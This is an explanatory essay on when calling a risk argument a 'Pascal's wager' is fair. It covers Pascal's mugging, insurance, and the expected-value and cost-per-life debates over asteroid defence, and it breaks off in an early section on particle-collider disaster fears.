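# The charge of Pascal's wager in debates over asteroids, particle colliders, pathogen research and climate change

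## What does it mean to call an argument a Pascal's wager?

Pascal's wager is an argument for belief in God that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal left among his unfinished notes when he died in 1662. Pascal argued that belief is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. A believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only something finite if not, so any chance at all that God exists is reason enough to believe.

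Most philosophers reject the argument, and people now use its name as a criticism in debates that have nothing to do with religion. When someone wants money spent or research stopped because of an unlikely disaster, critics often call the case a Pascal's wager, meaning that the disaster described is so enormous that the odds against it no longer seem to count. They have made this charge, or one close to it, against people who warn about asteroids, particle colliders, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and extreme climate change. The phrase can cover several different complaints, and whether the charge is fair depends on which one the critic is making.

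### The table and the step that does the work

Pascal's reasoning uses what decision theorists now call expected value, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson illustrate it in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The expected value of playing is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1), or $4.50. Declining is worth nothing, so someone who cares only about the money should play. If the coin is instead biased to land heads once in twenty tosses, with the same payoffs, the expected value becomes (0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × −1), a loss of 45 cents, and the same person should refuse.

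Pascal's own bet, in the modern layout that Hájek uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, looks like this:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The values f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. If God does not exist, f₁ is the value of a devout life and f₃ is the value of a worldly one. The expected value of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + (1 − p) × f₁, which is infinite. The expected value of wagering against God is (p × f₂) + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Anyone who maximises expected value must therefore wager for God.

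The argument depends on the product p × ∞, which is infinite for any p above zero. A reader who puts the odds that God exists at one in a trillion therefore gets the same answer as a reader who puts them at one in two. A change in the odds was enough to turn the coin bet from good to bad, but it can't do that here unless p falls to zero. Pascal assumed even odds in a preliminary version of the argument, a premise that the philosopher Ian Hacking called "monstrous", but the final version does without it.

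### Where the argument fails

The best-known reply is the many-gods objection. Pascal's second column, "God does not exist", includes many possibilities in which other gods exist. Diderot remarked in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The rival god doesn't have to belong to an actual religion. The philosopher Michael Martin imagined a "perverse master" who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If every such god has some positive probability, then belief and disbelief both carry an infinite expected reward, and the table gives no reason to choose one over the other.

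In Pascal's defense, George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets all have infinite expected value, one should take the bet most likely to win. Schlesinger and William Lycan added that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a perverse one, and hence more probable. That may be right, but the wager was supposed to work for people who had no idea how probable God was, and this version works only for people who can rank gods by probability.

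A reader can also avoid the wager's conclusion by assigning God's existence a probability of exactly zero. By the usual convention, zero times infinity is zero, so the infinite term vanishes and the choice depends on whether f₁ or f₃ is larger, which Pascal's table doesn't specify. But a probability of zero means that no future evidence could change the atheist's mind, and many philosophers think that a rational person reserves zero for contradictions. A more modest response is to decline to assign any probability. Pascal wrote that "Reason can decide nothing here", and a reader who agrees may conclude that there is no p to multiply by infinity.

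Hájek (2003) made his own objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*. He granted Pascal every premise but pointed out that wagering for God is not the only act with an infinite expected value. If someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads, the expected value is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is again infinite. The same holds for someone who will wager for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins, and even for someone who ignores the question and goes out for a beer, since there is always some chance that the drinker will end up a believer anyway. Every possible act ties for first place, so Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Schlesinger's rule of taking the most likely route to the prize would break the tie, but Hájek noted that this rule is not part of Pascal's argument. He traced the failure to the wager's main selling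 point, which is that multiplying by infinity makes the exact probability of God irrelevant, because it makes every other exact probability irrelevant too.

An expected-value calculation cannot justify a precaution against a disaster if it treats the disaster as infinitely bad. For example, no precaution reduces the chance of human extinction to exactly zero, so if extinction is an infinite loss, every policy, strict or lax, has the same infinitely bad expected value.

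### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that keeping infinity out of the calculation is not enough to solve the problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the result is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many threes in it. The number with four arrows is too large for any useful comparison, but it is finite.

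The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky's point was that a calculation of expected deaths can still favor handing over the five dollars. The standard formal methods give simpler hypotheses higher probability, and a threat can grow enormously while the sentence that describes it gets only a few symbols longer. The probability that the threat is real therefore falls much more slowly than the number of threatened deaths rises, and multiplying the two still gives a huge number.

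The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with exact figures and made Pascal the victim. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal refuses again, reasonably, because the more the man promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Before making another offer, he asks how probable it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one given up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. When he voices a doubt about infinite values, the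 mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite".

Hájek's objection fails if the reward is finite. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, his expected gain falls from 99 days to 49.5, so he does best by this measure to pay outright. The many-gods objection is also somewhat weaker. Infinite rewards on opposite sides are easy to offset because, as Yudkowsky observed, they are all the same size. Finite ones cancel only if the probabilities match, and a tiny mismatch multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 still outweighs everything else. Some philosophers reply that for every mugger there might be an opposite mugger who rewards refusal, but that is a claim about probabilities that needs defending.

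Pascal's original argument also works without an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson note that the wager has a finite audience, so there is a smallest positive probability that any reader gives to God's existence. A finite reward large enough to outweigh that probability makes the wager worth taking for every such reader. The wager and the mugging therefore both rely on a payoff so large that it outweighs even the lowest probability anyone gives it. Fanaticism is the view that one ought to choose this way, so that any chance, however small, of a large enough payoff is better than a modest good that is certain. It has serious defenders as well as critics.

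### Four complaints under one name

Someone who dismisses an argument as "just Pascal's wager" may mean that it treats the stakes as infinite. Philosophers have occasionally done this openly, as Anthony Kenny did in 1985 when, Hájek and Jackson report, he argued that worldwide nuclear war has a negative infinite utility. More often the assumption is implicit. In the 1970s, when biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, some opponents wanted a total ban because an experiment might conceivably produce a killer bacterium. *The Recombinant DNA Debate* (Stich 1978) quotes a union spokesman, Anthony Mazzocchi, on that possibility: if there is "even the smallest possibility of occurring, we must assume it will occur". Mazzocchi did not mention infinity, but a person who would ban the research at any probability above zero is reasoning as if the loss were infinite,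 because no finite loss would justify that. One way to test an argument for this assumption is to check whether making the probability much smaller, say a thousand times, could ever change the conclusion.

A critic may instead mean that the probability is tiny. This fits the mugging better than the wager, since Pascal's argument works just as well at even odds. Someone can accept that an argument uses honest finite numbers and still feel that one chance in 10 quadrillion is no reason to give up a wallet. The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but deciding where to put it is notoriously hard. Hájek and Jackson retell a case that shows why. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and, in return for someone's wallet, will release it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is minute, yet handing over the wallet seems much more reasonable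 than it does with the mugger, and Hájek and Jackson doubt that a well-placed threshold would explain the difference.

One plausible explanation is where the numbers come from. Los Angeles has weather records, whereas Bostrom's Pascal had only the mugger's word and appearance to go on, and he gave a figure because the mugger pressed him for one. Had he said one in 10 quintillion, a thousand times less, the expected gain would have been a tenth of a day and he would have kept his wallet. The objection is that his decision depended on an invented probability, and a probability doesn't have to be small to be invented. In the original wager, Pascal's even odds were invented too. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't give it a 50 percent chance of winning, and ignorance about God is no better a reason for choosing 50 percent.

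Another objection is that the same reasoning would support the opposite action. This is the many-gods objection applied to practical decisions. Stich raised it against the proposed ban on gene splicing. The research might lead to disaster, but a changing climate might also one day threaten a mass famine that only scientists who knew how to alter crops quickly could prevent. If a bare possibility of disaster were enough to forbid something, it would rule out both the research and the ban. The chapter *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) opens with a similar pair of stories, in which humans go extinct through global warming if they burn fossil fuel, and through economic collapse and nuclear war if they give it up.

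How much a critic must prove for this complaint to succeed depends on whether the losses are infinite or finite. If both disasters count as infinite losses, the critic only has to show that each is possible. Leben made this argument about AI in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), where he let ordinary finite benefits settle the matter because there were infinite losses on both sides. If the losses are finite, the critic has to show that the opposite disaster is about as likely and about as bad, so an outlandish opposite scenario is not enough to cancel a well-supported one.

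### What high stakes do not show

House insurance is a useful test, because the stakes are high and hardly anyone thinks buying it is irrational. The online chapter *Insurance* describes an owner with $1,010,000, of which $1,000,000 is the house. The chance of losing the house to fire is one in a thousand, so the expected loss is $1,000. A policy costs $1,100. Measured in dollars, the policy is a bad bet, as insurance usually is, because the insurer has to cover its costs. But a dollar matters more to someone who has almost nothing left, so the chapter uses the logarithm of the owner's wealth instead of the wealth itself. On that measure the owner averages 13.8208 without insurance and gets 13.8244 with it, so the owner should buy the policy.

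None of the four complaints applies here. The loss is ruinous but finite, and the decision depends on the odds. On the same assumptions, the owner should pay at most about $4,650 for the policy. If the chance of fire were one in ten thousand, that maximum would drop to about $466, and the $1,100 policy would not be worth buying. A chance of one in a thousand is small by everyday standards, but it is ten trillion times larger than the chance Bostrom's Pascal accepted when he gave up his wallet.

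Real insurers also base their probabilities on observed frequencies. About 5 percent of insured American homeowners file a claim of some kind each year, and fire and lightning claims paid $83,991 on average between 2018 and 2022, according to Insurance Information Institute figures in PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024). Such frequencies are dependable because insurers have many customers. In an example from Econlib, if 100,000 people each run an independent 1 percent risk, about 1,000 of them will suffer the loss, and 1,100 losses in a year would be exceptionally unlikely. Finally, there is no equally credible story in which buying the policy causes the fire.

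The comparison shows that enormous stakes do not by themselves make an argument fallacious. It does not show that any particular precaution is worthwhile, because few of the disasters that people argue about come with a table of past claims. Yudkowsky's post *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) criticised a confusion about large stakes that he had noticed in arguments about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Someone mentions a large payoff, and the listener recognises the shape of Pascal's wager and infers that the probability must be tiny, without having examined it. Yudkowsky thought that cryonics had a fair chance of working on ordinary scientific grounds, and that the ways in which it might backfire were too exotic to balance the benefits. Readers may well disagree with him about cryonics and still accept his point about the inference,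 because the size of a payoff is not evidence about its probability.

### By name and in substance

Critics can make the charge by naming Pascal or by describing the fault without mentioning him. *Pascal's Green Wager*, an article in the magazine First Things, names him in its headline and discusses the economist Paul Krugman's argument that uncertainty is an important reason to act on climate change. Critics who don't mention Pascal may object, for instance, that an opponent assigns a disaster "infinite negative utility", or that no probability above zero would be low enough to satisfy the opponent.

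Stich first argued that a ban on gene splicing would need the principle that people must give up every activity that might possibly end in catastrophe. This principle would rule out most of science. The next compound that a chemist makes might be an uncontainable carcinogen, and an experiment in pollination might yield a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. Stich then remarked that Pascal had argued in the same way, but his case against the ban would have been just as strong without the comparison.

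Calling an argument a Pascal's wager is a much weaker criticism without a specific objection behind it. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes how readers responded to the blogger's argument for caring about insects, which was meant to hold even for someone who thought there was only a 10 percent chance that insects feel. Many called it a Pascal's mugging. Ten percent may be too high or poorly supported, but it is not tiny, and the blogger could not tell from the label which complaint to answer. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 essay on the mugging, opens by setting aside a "bastardized version" in which the term covers any argument with low odds and huge stakes. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry also warns against using the term for high-stakes cases regardless of their probability.

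A critic who writes only "Pascal's wager" still has to explain which of the four complaints they mean. Anyone can check a more specific charge, such as "infinite negative utility", against what the accused person published, including any probability they gave.

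## Does the case for asteroid defence rest on infinite stakes?

Asteroid defence, which specialists call planetary defence, involves finding asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's and developing ways to push one off course if it is heading here. There is no clear case in recorded history of an impact destroying a city, and scientists dispute whether one has ever killed anyone. Critics of asteroid defence seem to make the charge of Pascal's wager only in substance, without naming Pascal, although a costly precaution against something nobody has seen happen seems open to it. The people who mention Pascal are mainly supporters of asteroid defence. The EA Forum essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, for instance, cites it as a reasonable response to tiny odds.

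### The doubters

The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel came closest to making the charge in an article for Big Think. He wrote that even the smart and famous people calling for asteroid defences had fallen for "a common human fallacy", misjudging risks that combine low odds with great consequences. By his estimate, a person's chance of dying in an asteroid strike is about 1 in 70 million a year. That comes to about 100 deaths a year worldwide, fewer than from lightning or floods. He concluded that defending against asteroids "simply isn't worth the investment", though it might be in a few thousand years.

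Siegel's figures don't settle the matter, because he never says how much preventing a death is worth. The US government has valued an American life at more than $9.1 million, according to Insurance Journal (2017). At $9.1 million each, 100 deaths a year are a loss of $910 million a year. Siegel was glad to see money go elsewhere when Sentinel, a proposed asteroid-hunting telescope, failed to raise $450 million. But the telescope would have been worth its cost if it prevented five of those deaths a year for ten years. A much lower value for a life would reverse that conclusion, so the disagreement is about the value of a life as much as the odds of an impact.

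Charles Bolden, then head of NASA, told Congress in 2013 that an impact was not something to "worry about in the near term". In *Heaven Can't Wait*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2015) used the remark as the epigraph for a critique of current policy.

The best quotation for doubters of asteroid defence comes from the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who wrote in a 1989 book that "a wise gambler sticks with the straight odds" and that by this measure society should worry more about cigarettes and drunk driving. But in the next sentence, which Marks (2022) quotes in *The Worst Case*, they say that an impact poses a greater yearly threat to each person than asbestos insulation, firecrackers or nuclear power. Neither man opposed asteroid defence, and Morrison later chaired the NASA study that proposed the first systematic search.

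Marks objects that their gambler looks at probability and ignores consequences. This seems unfair, because the yearly threat to each person is the chance of an impact multiplied by the share of humanity it would kill, which already includes the consequences. The gambler only refuses to give a billion deaths extra weight for coming all at once.

### How the risk is calculated

Chapman and Morrison published the first comprehensive calculation of expected deaths from impacts in 1994. The physicist Mark Boslough (2019) explains the method in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*. For each size of asteroid or comet, the analyst multiplies the number of impacts expected per year by the average number of people each would kill, then adds up the results for all sizes. For smaller objects, Chapman and Morrison based their estimates of deaths on the known effects of nuclear explosions.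 They assumed that the impact of an object more than about 1.5 kilometres in diameter would disrupt the global climate and kill at least a quarter of humanity. Their total was about 3,000 deaths a year.

Most of that total comes from impacts much smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs. According to Bucknam and Gold's *Asteroid Threat?*, a 1.5-kilometre asteroid hits Earth about once every 500,000 years and could kill up to 1.5 billion people. That averages out to as many as 3,000 deaths a year. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, about the size of the dinosaur killer, hits about once every 100 million years. Even if it killed all eight billion people now alive, it would add 80 deaths a year to the average. Chapman and Morrison's case for searching the sky would therefore be nearly as strong if human extinction were impossible.

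An average of this kind is unintuitive because almost every year has no deaths. Bucknam and Gold estimate that a 1.5-kilometre asteroid decimates one generation for every 20,000 that escape. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, conceded that the yearly average is "meaningless to most people" and thought it more useful to ask when and where the next impact would happen.

The total also depends on how large an asteroid has to be to cause a global catastrophe, which nobody knows. An appendix to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) uses 3 kilometres as the best estimate. Astronomers had already found every near-Earth asteroid of that size, so the appendix puts the chance of a global catastrophe from an asteroid this century at zero, leaving aside comets that rarely visit the inner solar system. If the threshold is 1.5 kilometres, about 30 dangerous asteroids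 were still undiscovered. A reader can dispute either threshold, but these numbers don't depend on how much is at stake.

### Why a search lowers the risk

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the roughly 1,000 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Halfway through, it was spending roughly $3 million a year on the search, according to Morrison. Astronomers have since passed the goal, and Boslough puts the remaining risk from impacts of all sizes at about 100 deaths a year. Official estimates also fell. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites a NASA forecast of roughly 150 deaths a year for 2008 and a National Research Council figure of 91 in 2010.

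Tracking asteroids can lower the estimated chance of an impact without changing any asteroid's course. Each one either will or won't hit Earth this century, but nobody knows which before the search. Suppose that 1,000 asteroids together have a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing an impact this century, and that each is equally likely to hit. If astronomers track 950 of them and find that none is on a collision course, only the other 50 could still hit, so the estimated chance falls by a factor of 20, to 1 in 100,000.

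The real figures are close to that. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) puts the chance per century of an impact by an object 1 to 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 5,000 before the search and 1 in 120,000 after it. For asteroids of 10 kilometres or more, the chance fell from 1 in 1.5 million to about 1 in 150 million.

Marks dislikes calling an asteroid search "risk reduction", because a search does not stop an asteroid that is on its way and only a working defence could. That is true, but people deciding how much to spend can go only by what they know. Boslough compares a search to looking both ways before crossing the street. Looking doesn't stop a car, but it gives the pedestrian a chance to wait, and one who sees an empty road has good reason to feel safer.

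At one point early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called 2024 YR4 a 3.1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Econlib's *Why I'm Not Very Worried About the 2032 Asteroid* multiplied that figure by the share of the planet that is land (29 percent) and by the share with more than 50 people per square mile (about 10 percent), which gave a 1 in 1,112 chance of a strike on a populated area. The calculation assumes that the asteroid was equally likely to come down anywhere, but the approach is sensible. Both the odds and the damage were of an ordinary size, and the asteroid's hazard rating at the time meant localised destruction. Further observations soon cut the chance of an Earth impact to almost nothing, although the asteroid's course had not changed.

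### Putting a price on it

Richard Posner, an American judge who also wrote on economics, offered a rule of thumb in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. As Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* gives it, spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. This is better read as an upper limit, since it assumes the money would remove the risk entirely. Posner applied the same approach to particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) examined whether one method could work for all four risks.

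The Insurance Journal column, which uses Posner's figures, calls the loss in a disaster that ends the human race "essentially infinite", and a critic could fairly quote that line as evidence for the charge. But the calculation that follows is finite. Posner valued a life at $2 million, so an impact that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. A British task force put the odds of such an impact at 1 in 250,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $12 billion a year. The column concludes that NASA's budget for near-Earth objects, then $50 million, was much too low.

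If the odds were a thousand times smaller, the same multiplication would give $12 million a year, and NASA would have been spending too much. An infinite loss would have justified any budget at either probability. The columnist may believe that extinction is infinitely bad, but the argument for a bigger budget doesn't depend on that belief.

Other estimates are lower. According to Reason, Posner also based a calculation on what people pay to avoid everyday dangers. If an average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, she should pay about $3.50 to avoid the much smaller risk from asteroids. Together, 280 million Americans would then pay about $1 billion a year. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, reached the same total with a different method. According to Boslough, Rees assumed an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, valued each life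 at several million dollars and added ten years of the world's economic output for the cost of recovery.

The estimate that sounds most like Pascal's wager appears in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020). The article values all present and future human lives at $50,000 each, for a total of $150 quintillion, and reports the writer Bryan Walsh's conclusion that spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic impact would make economic sense. The article calls that amount preposterous, since it is more than nine times the size of the world economy.

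The assumed odds of extinction contribute at least as much to this result as the inclusion of future generations. Spending $750 trillion to protect $150 quintillion implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction every year. That is close to the task force's figure for an impact that kills 1.5 billion people. Impacts on the scale of the dinosaur killer are about 500 times rarer, and using their frequency lowers the spending figure to $1.5 trillion a year. With Newberry's odds for after the search, which work out to 1 in 15 billion a year, it falls to $10 billion. That is in the same range as the figure from Posner's method, which leaves out future people.

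Someone can accept all of these odds and still prefer to spend the money on something else. Boslough repeats an observation from the early 1990s that antibiotics costing 25 cents a treatment could have prevented most of the world's 3.6 million yearly deaths from pneumonia, but nobody had found the money. He adds that most of the people at risk from asteroids are poor people whom governments already fail to help, and that starvation and malaria are far more likely to kill them. This objection is about priorities, and it would also apply to a road-safety programme that cost too much per life saved.

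### How much depends on future generations

An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says of an extinction-level impact that "its improbability is outweighed by its potential death toll". That sentence alone could describe Pascal's mugging, but the same passage also claims that asteroid defence costs less per life saved than most investments in medicine, which readers can check.

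Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimates the cost per year of life saved by preventing impacts large enough to kill everyone. As Marks summarises it, the paper assumes that the chance of such an impact is one in a million over the next century, that a system to detect and deflect large objects costs $20 billion, and that 10 billion people are alive in any given year. Suppose also that humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 10 billion × 1,000, or 10 trillion, years of life. One-millionth of that is 10 million years, so a perfect system would cost $2,000 for each year of life it could expect to save. Matheny's figure is $4,000, which corresponds to a system that works half the time. American health programmes commonly spend up to $100,000 to give one person another year of life, so the system is very good value by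 that standard.

Asteroid defence is a bargain in Matheny's calculation only because it includes future generations. If we count only people now alive, and assume there are 10 billion of them with about 40 years left each, extinction would destroy 400 billion years of life. A system that works half the time would then save 200,000 years in expectation, at $100,000 per year of life saved. That equals the benchmark, so the system would be only just worth buying.

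The estimated odds have also fallen since 2007. If the chance is now 1 in 150 million per century, each of these costs rises by a factor of 150. The system would cost $600,000 per year of life with a 1,000-year future and $15 million without one. It would meet the benchmark only if humanity lasted at least another 6,000 years. The older calculation did not depend on that assumption. Many people would accept it, but they would need to argue for it.

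Newberry estimates that past asteroid searches, which cost about $600 million, cost about $31,600 per life saved even if no impact could ever cause extinction. He uses the old odds of 1 in 5,000 for an impact by an object between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that advance warning gives a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. The cost per life saved is roughly nine times what the best charities need, but far below the $9 million or so at which American agencies value a life. Newberry treats this estimate as the robust result.

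Newberry's other estimates count future people, and he calls them a tentative upper bound. If humanity might one day fill the solar system, he calculates, each dollar spent on searching saved about 500 million future lives. Here the reasoning does start to resemble Pascal's mugging. Even if the probability were a million times smaller, each dollar would still save hundreds of lives. The conclusion is then no longer sensitive to the evidence about asteroids and depends mostly on a guess about how many people will live in the distant future, a guess that his case for past searches doesn't need.

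His case for further searching is weaker than it looks, though. He estimates that spending $1.2 billion to address the remaining 1 in 120,000 chance would cost $75,000 per life saved, but this time he leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, which is still acceptable by American standards but hundreds of times what a good charity needs to save a life.

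### Boslough and Marks on infinite value

Boslough raises the Pascalian argument for asteroid defence, writing that one could say the planet and the human species have infinite value, which would make any nonzero chance of losing them an infinite risk. He asks whether that would make it worth "going into debt and breaking the economy" to stop something that almost certainly won't happen in the foreseeable future. He doesn't answer the question, but sets extinction aside and continues with an ordinary risk assessment in deaths per year.

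His popular essay *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* includes an example with finite stakes. Someone is 99.999 percent sure that a gun is unloaded, and must choose between firing it at their own head and shooting their phone. If their life is worth a billion dollars to them, a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it is equivalent to losing $10,000, which is more than the phone cost. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, the equivalent loss would be $10, and on paper, at least, they should save the phone.

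Boslough sets this question aside without answering it, but he says that the human race is arguably worth more to us than the sum of its members. If so, his method of counting deaths per year understates how bad extinction would be, which is the opposite of Pascal's error of overstating the stakes.

Marks wants a much larger effort than Boslough does. He worries about an object 10 kilometres across, possibly a comet, that telescopes might not detect until it was about as far out as Jupiter and less than a year from Earth. He argues for having nuclear explosives ready to launch, because building and testing a mission from scratch would take far longer than a year. He describes human extinction as a "virtually infinite" consequence, and adds in a footnote that in some cases "probability is irrelevant and the mere possibility is sufficient" to justify a significant response.

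The footnote is an example of the catastrophe argument, the claim that the mere possibility of a catastrophe, however improbable, justifies preventing it. This is what critics in this debate should be looking for. Stich's objection to the proposed ban on gene splicing applies here too. Marks acknowledges that keeping nuclear weapons on permanent standby might also end civilisation, so if mere possibility were enough, it would also count against his own proposal.

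Marks doesn't rely on the footnote, however. He grants that extinction may not literally have infinite negative value, and he cites Matheny's figure of $4,000 per year of life as evidence that a strong defence would be affordable. He then goes beyond that evidence by asking whether anyone could seriously say that even a trillion dollars would be too much. On Matheny's assumptions someone could, because a trillion dollars is 50 times the price of Matheny's system and would raise the cost to $200,000 per year of life, twice the benchmark.

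He also argues that the low probability matters less than the fact that we have "no idea when the next one will occur". But the probability already accounts for our uncertainty about the date. If impacts of this size happen about once in 100 million years, at unpredictable times, the chance of one in the next century is about one in a million.

His point about comets is better. The searches' reassuring results are almost all about asteroids, because comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are very hard to see. Newberry thinks the chance of a catastrophic comet impact may be about as high as the remaining chance from asteroids, around 1 in 120,000 per century, and that tracking comets would be considerably more expensive. One can argue for a standing defence from those estimates without appealing to infinite stakes.

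### The deflection dilemma

A standing defence has dangers of its own. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any method of deflecting a large asteroid could also do great damage to Earth, and much sooner than nature would. The same method could be used to push an asteroid towards Earth, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. Marks extends it to nuclear explosives, which he describes as the only mature technology for stopping a 10-kilometre object, because people could use them directly against each other.

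Even an honest attempt at deflection could start a conflict. Morrison describes an asteroid due to hit Country A. Engineers push it gradually, so its predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface until the asteroid is on course to miss. Along the way, that point crosses Countries B, C and D, which were not in danger before. If the push fails halfway, the asteroid hits one of them. Marks imagines Russia threatening to retaliate when the United States, trying to make an asteroid miss the Earth, moves the predicted impact point from American territory to Moscow.

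These are countervailing risks, which are dangers that the precaution itself creates or increases. They play the same role as the rival gods in the reply to Pascal, but are much more credible. If losses are finite, the danger from the defence can be weighed against the danger from asteroids, and the comparison does not favour a nuclear system. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid impact is about 1 in 150 million per century. If keeping nuclear explosives ready to launch raised the chance of an equally destructive war by more than that, they would do more harm than good against such asteroids. Nobody has measured the increase, but a small one would be enough. Including comets and smaller asteroids strengthens the case for the system, though the threats it addresses would still be very unlikely.

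Marks replies that every technology powerful enough to stop an asteroid will be open to misuse, so there is little to gain by waiting for a safer one. If he is right, that could equally be a reason never to build the system. He does mention a proposal for spacefaring nations to control it jointly, which might reduce the danger.

The dilemma is less severe for small asteroids. In 2022 NASA's DART mission successfully deflected one by crashing a spacecraft into it. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an EA Forum essay that revisits the dilemma, mentions the test and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that "no other existential risk is as well-handled". It adds that Ord, too, recognises the danger of misuse. Most of the current debate about funding concerns telescopes, which cannot deflect asteroids.

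### The case for new telescopes

With most of the large asteroids accounted for, astronomers have turned to those that could destroy a city or a region. In 2005 Morrison was unsure this would be worthwhile, because it would mean spending at least ten times as much on a risk at least ten times smaller. He thought the answer might depend on "accounting assumptions".

Asa Palley and four colleagues try to supply those assumptions in *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a study in Management Science. According to the Darden School of Business, where Palley teaches, they built a decision tree with more than 200 branches and estimated the probability of each one. They found that asteroids of 140 metres or less now pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 metres or more. There are far more of the small ones, an estimated 150,000,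 and astronomers have located almost none of them.

The researchers then evaluated two telescopes: the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025 and which they estimated would cost $700 million to build and run, and NEO Surveyor, an $800 million space telescope that NASA plans to launch in 2027. The result depended mainly on the value assigned to a human life. Rubin is worth its cost if that value is above $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor is worthwhile above $3 million. The US road-safety agency currently uses about $14.2 million, so both telescopes easily pass by American standards. Published values for other countries and situations go as low as $45,000, and at that value neither telescope would be worth building.

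## Was the fear of particle colliders a Pascal's wager?

A particle collider speeds up two beams of atomic nuclei, or of the particles inside them, and crashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999, and again in 2008, some people feared that a new collider might create something that would destroy the Earth. This fear seems closer to Pascal's wager than asteroid defence does, because the imagined loss was the whole planet and no such accident had ever happened, so its probability couldn't be estimated from past frequency. Some commentators have explicitly compared the fear to Pascal's wager, and others have made the same point without mentioning Pascal. But the most careful critics of the colliders argued with finite numbers taken from the physicists who defended the machines.

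### The Brookhaven review

In the summer of 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together. *Scientific American* printed a letter asking about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the machine could not make them, but he mentioned a more exotic possibility, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that journalists besieged the laboratory anyway. Its director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished by the end of September.

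A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positively charged, and might absorb them and keep growing. In the worst case it would consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the physicists Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, listed what would have to be true for strange matter from a collision to cause a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, a collision would have to produce one, and its charge would have to be negative. They thought each of these unlikely and declared a disaster "firmly excluded" by well-established physics. They said the same of black holes, and of a collision tipping empty space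 into a lower-energy state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light.

### What cosmic rays show

Jaffe and colleagues also offered evidence that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. They include heavy nuclei such as iron, and they have been striking the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for billions of years. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, one should have converted the Moon into strange matter long ago. That has not happened, so such collisions must produce dangerous strangelets extremely rarely, if ever. RHIC would add only about 200 billion collisions in ten years, a tiny number by comparison.

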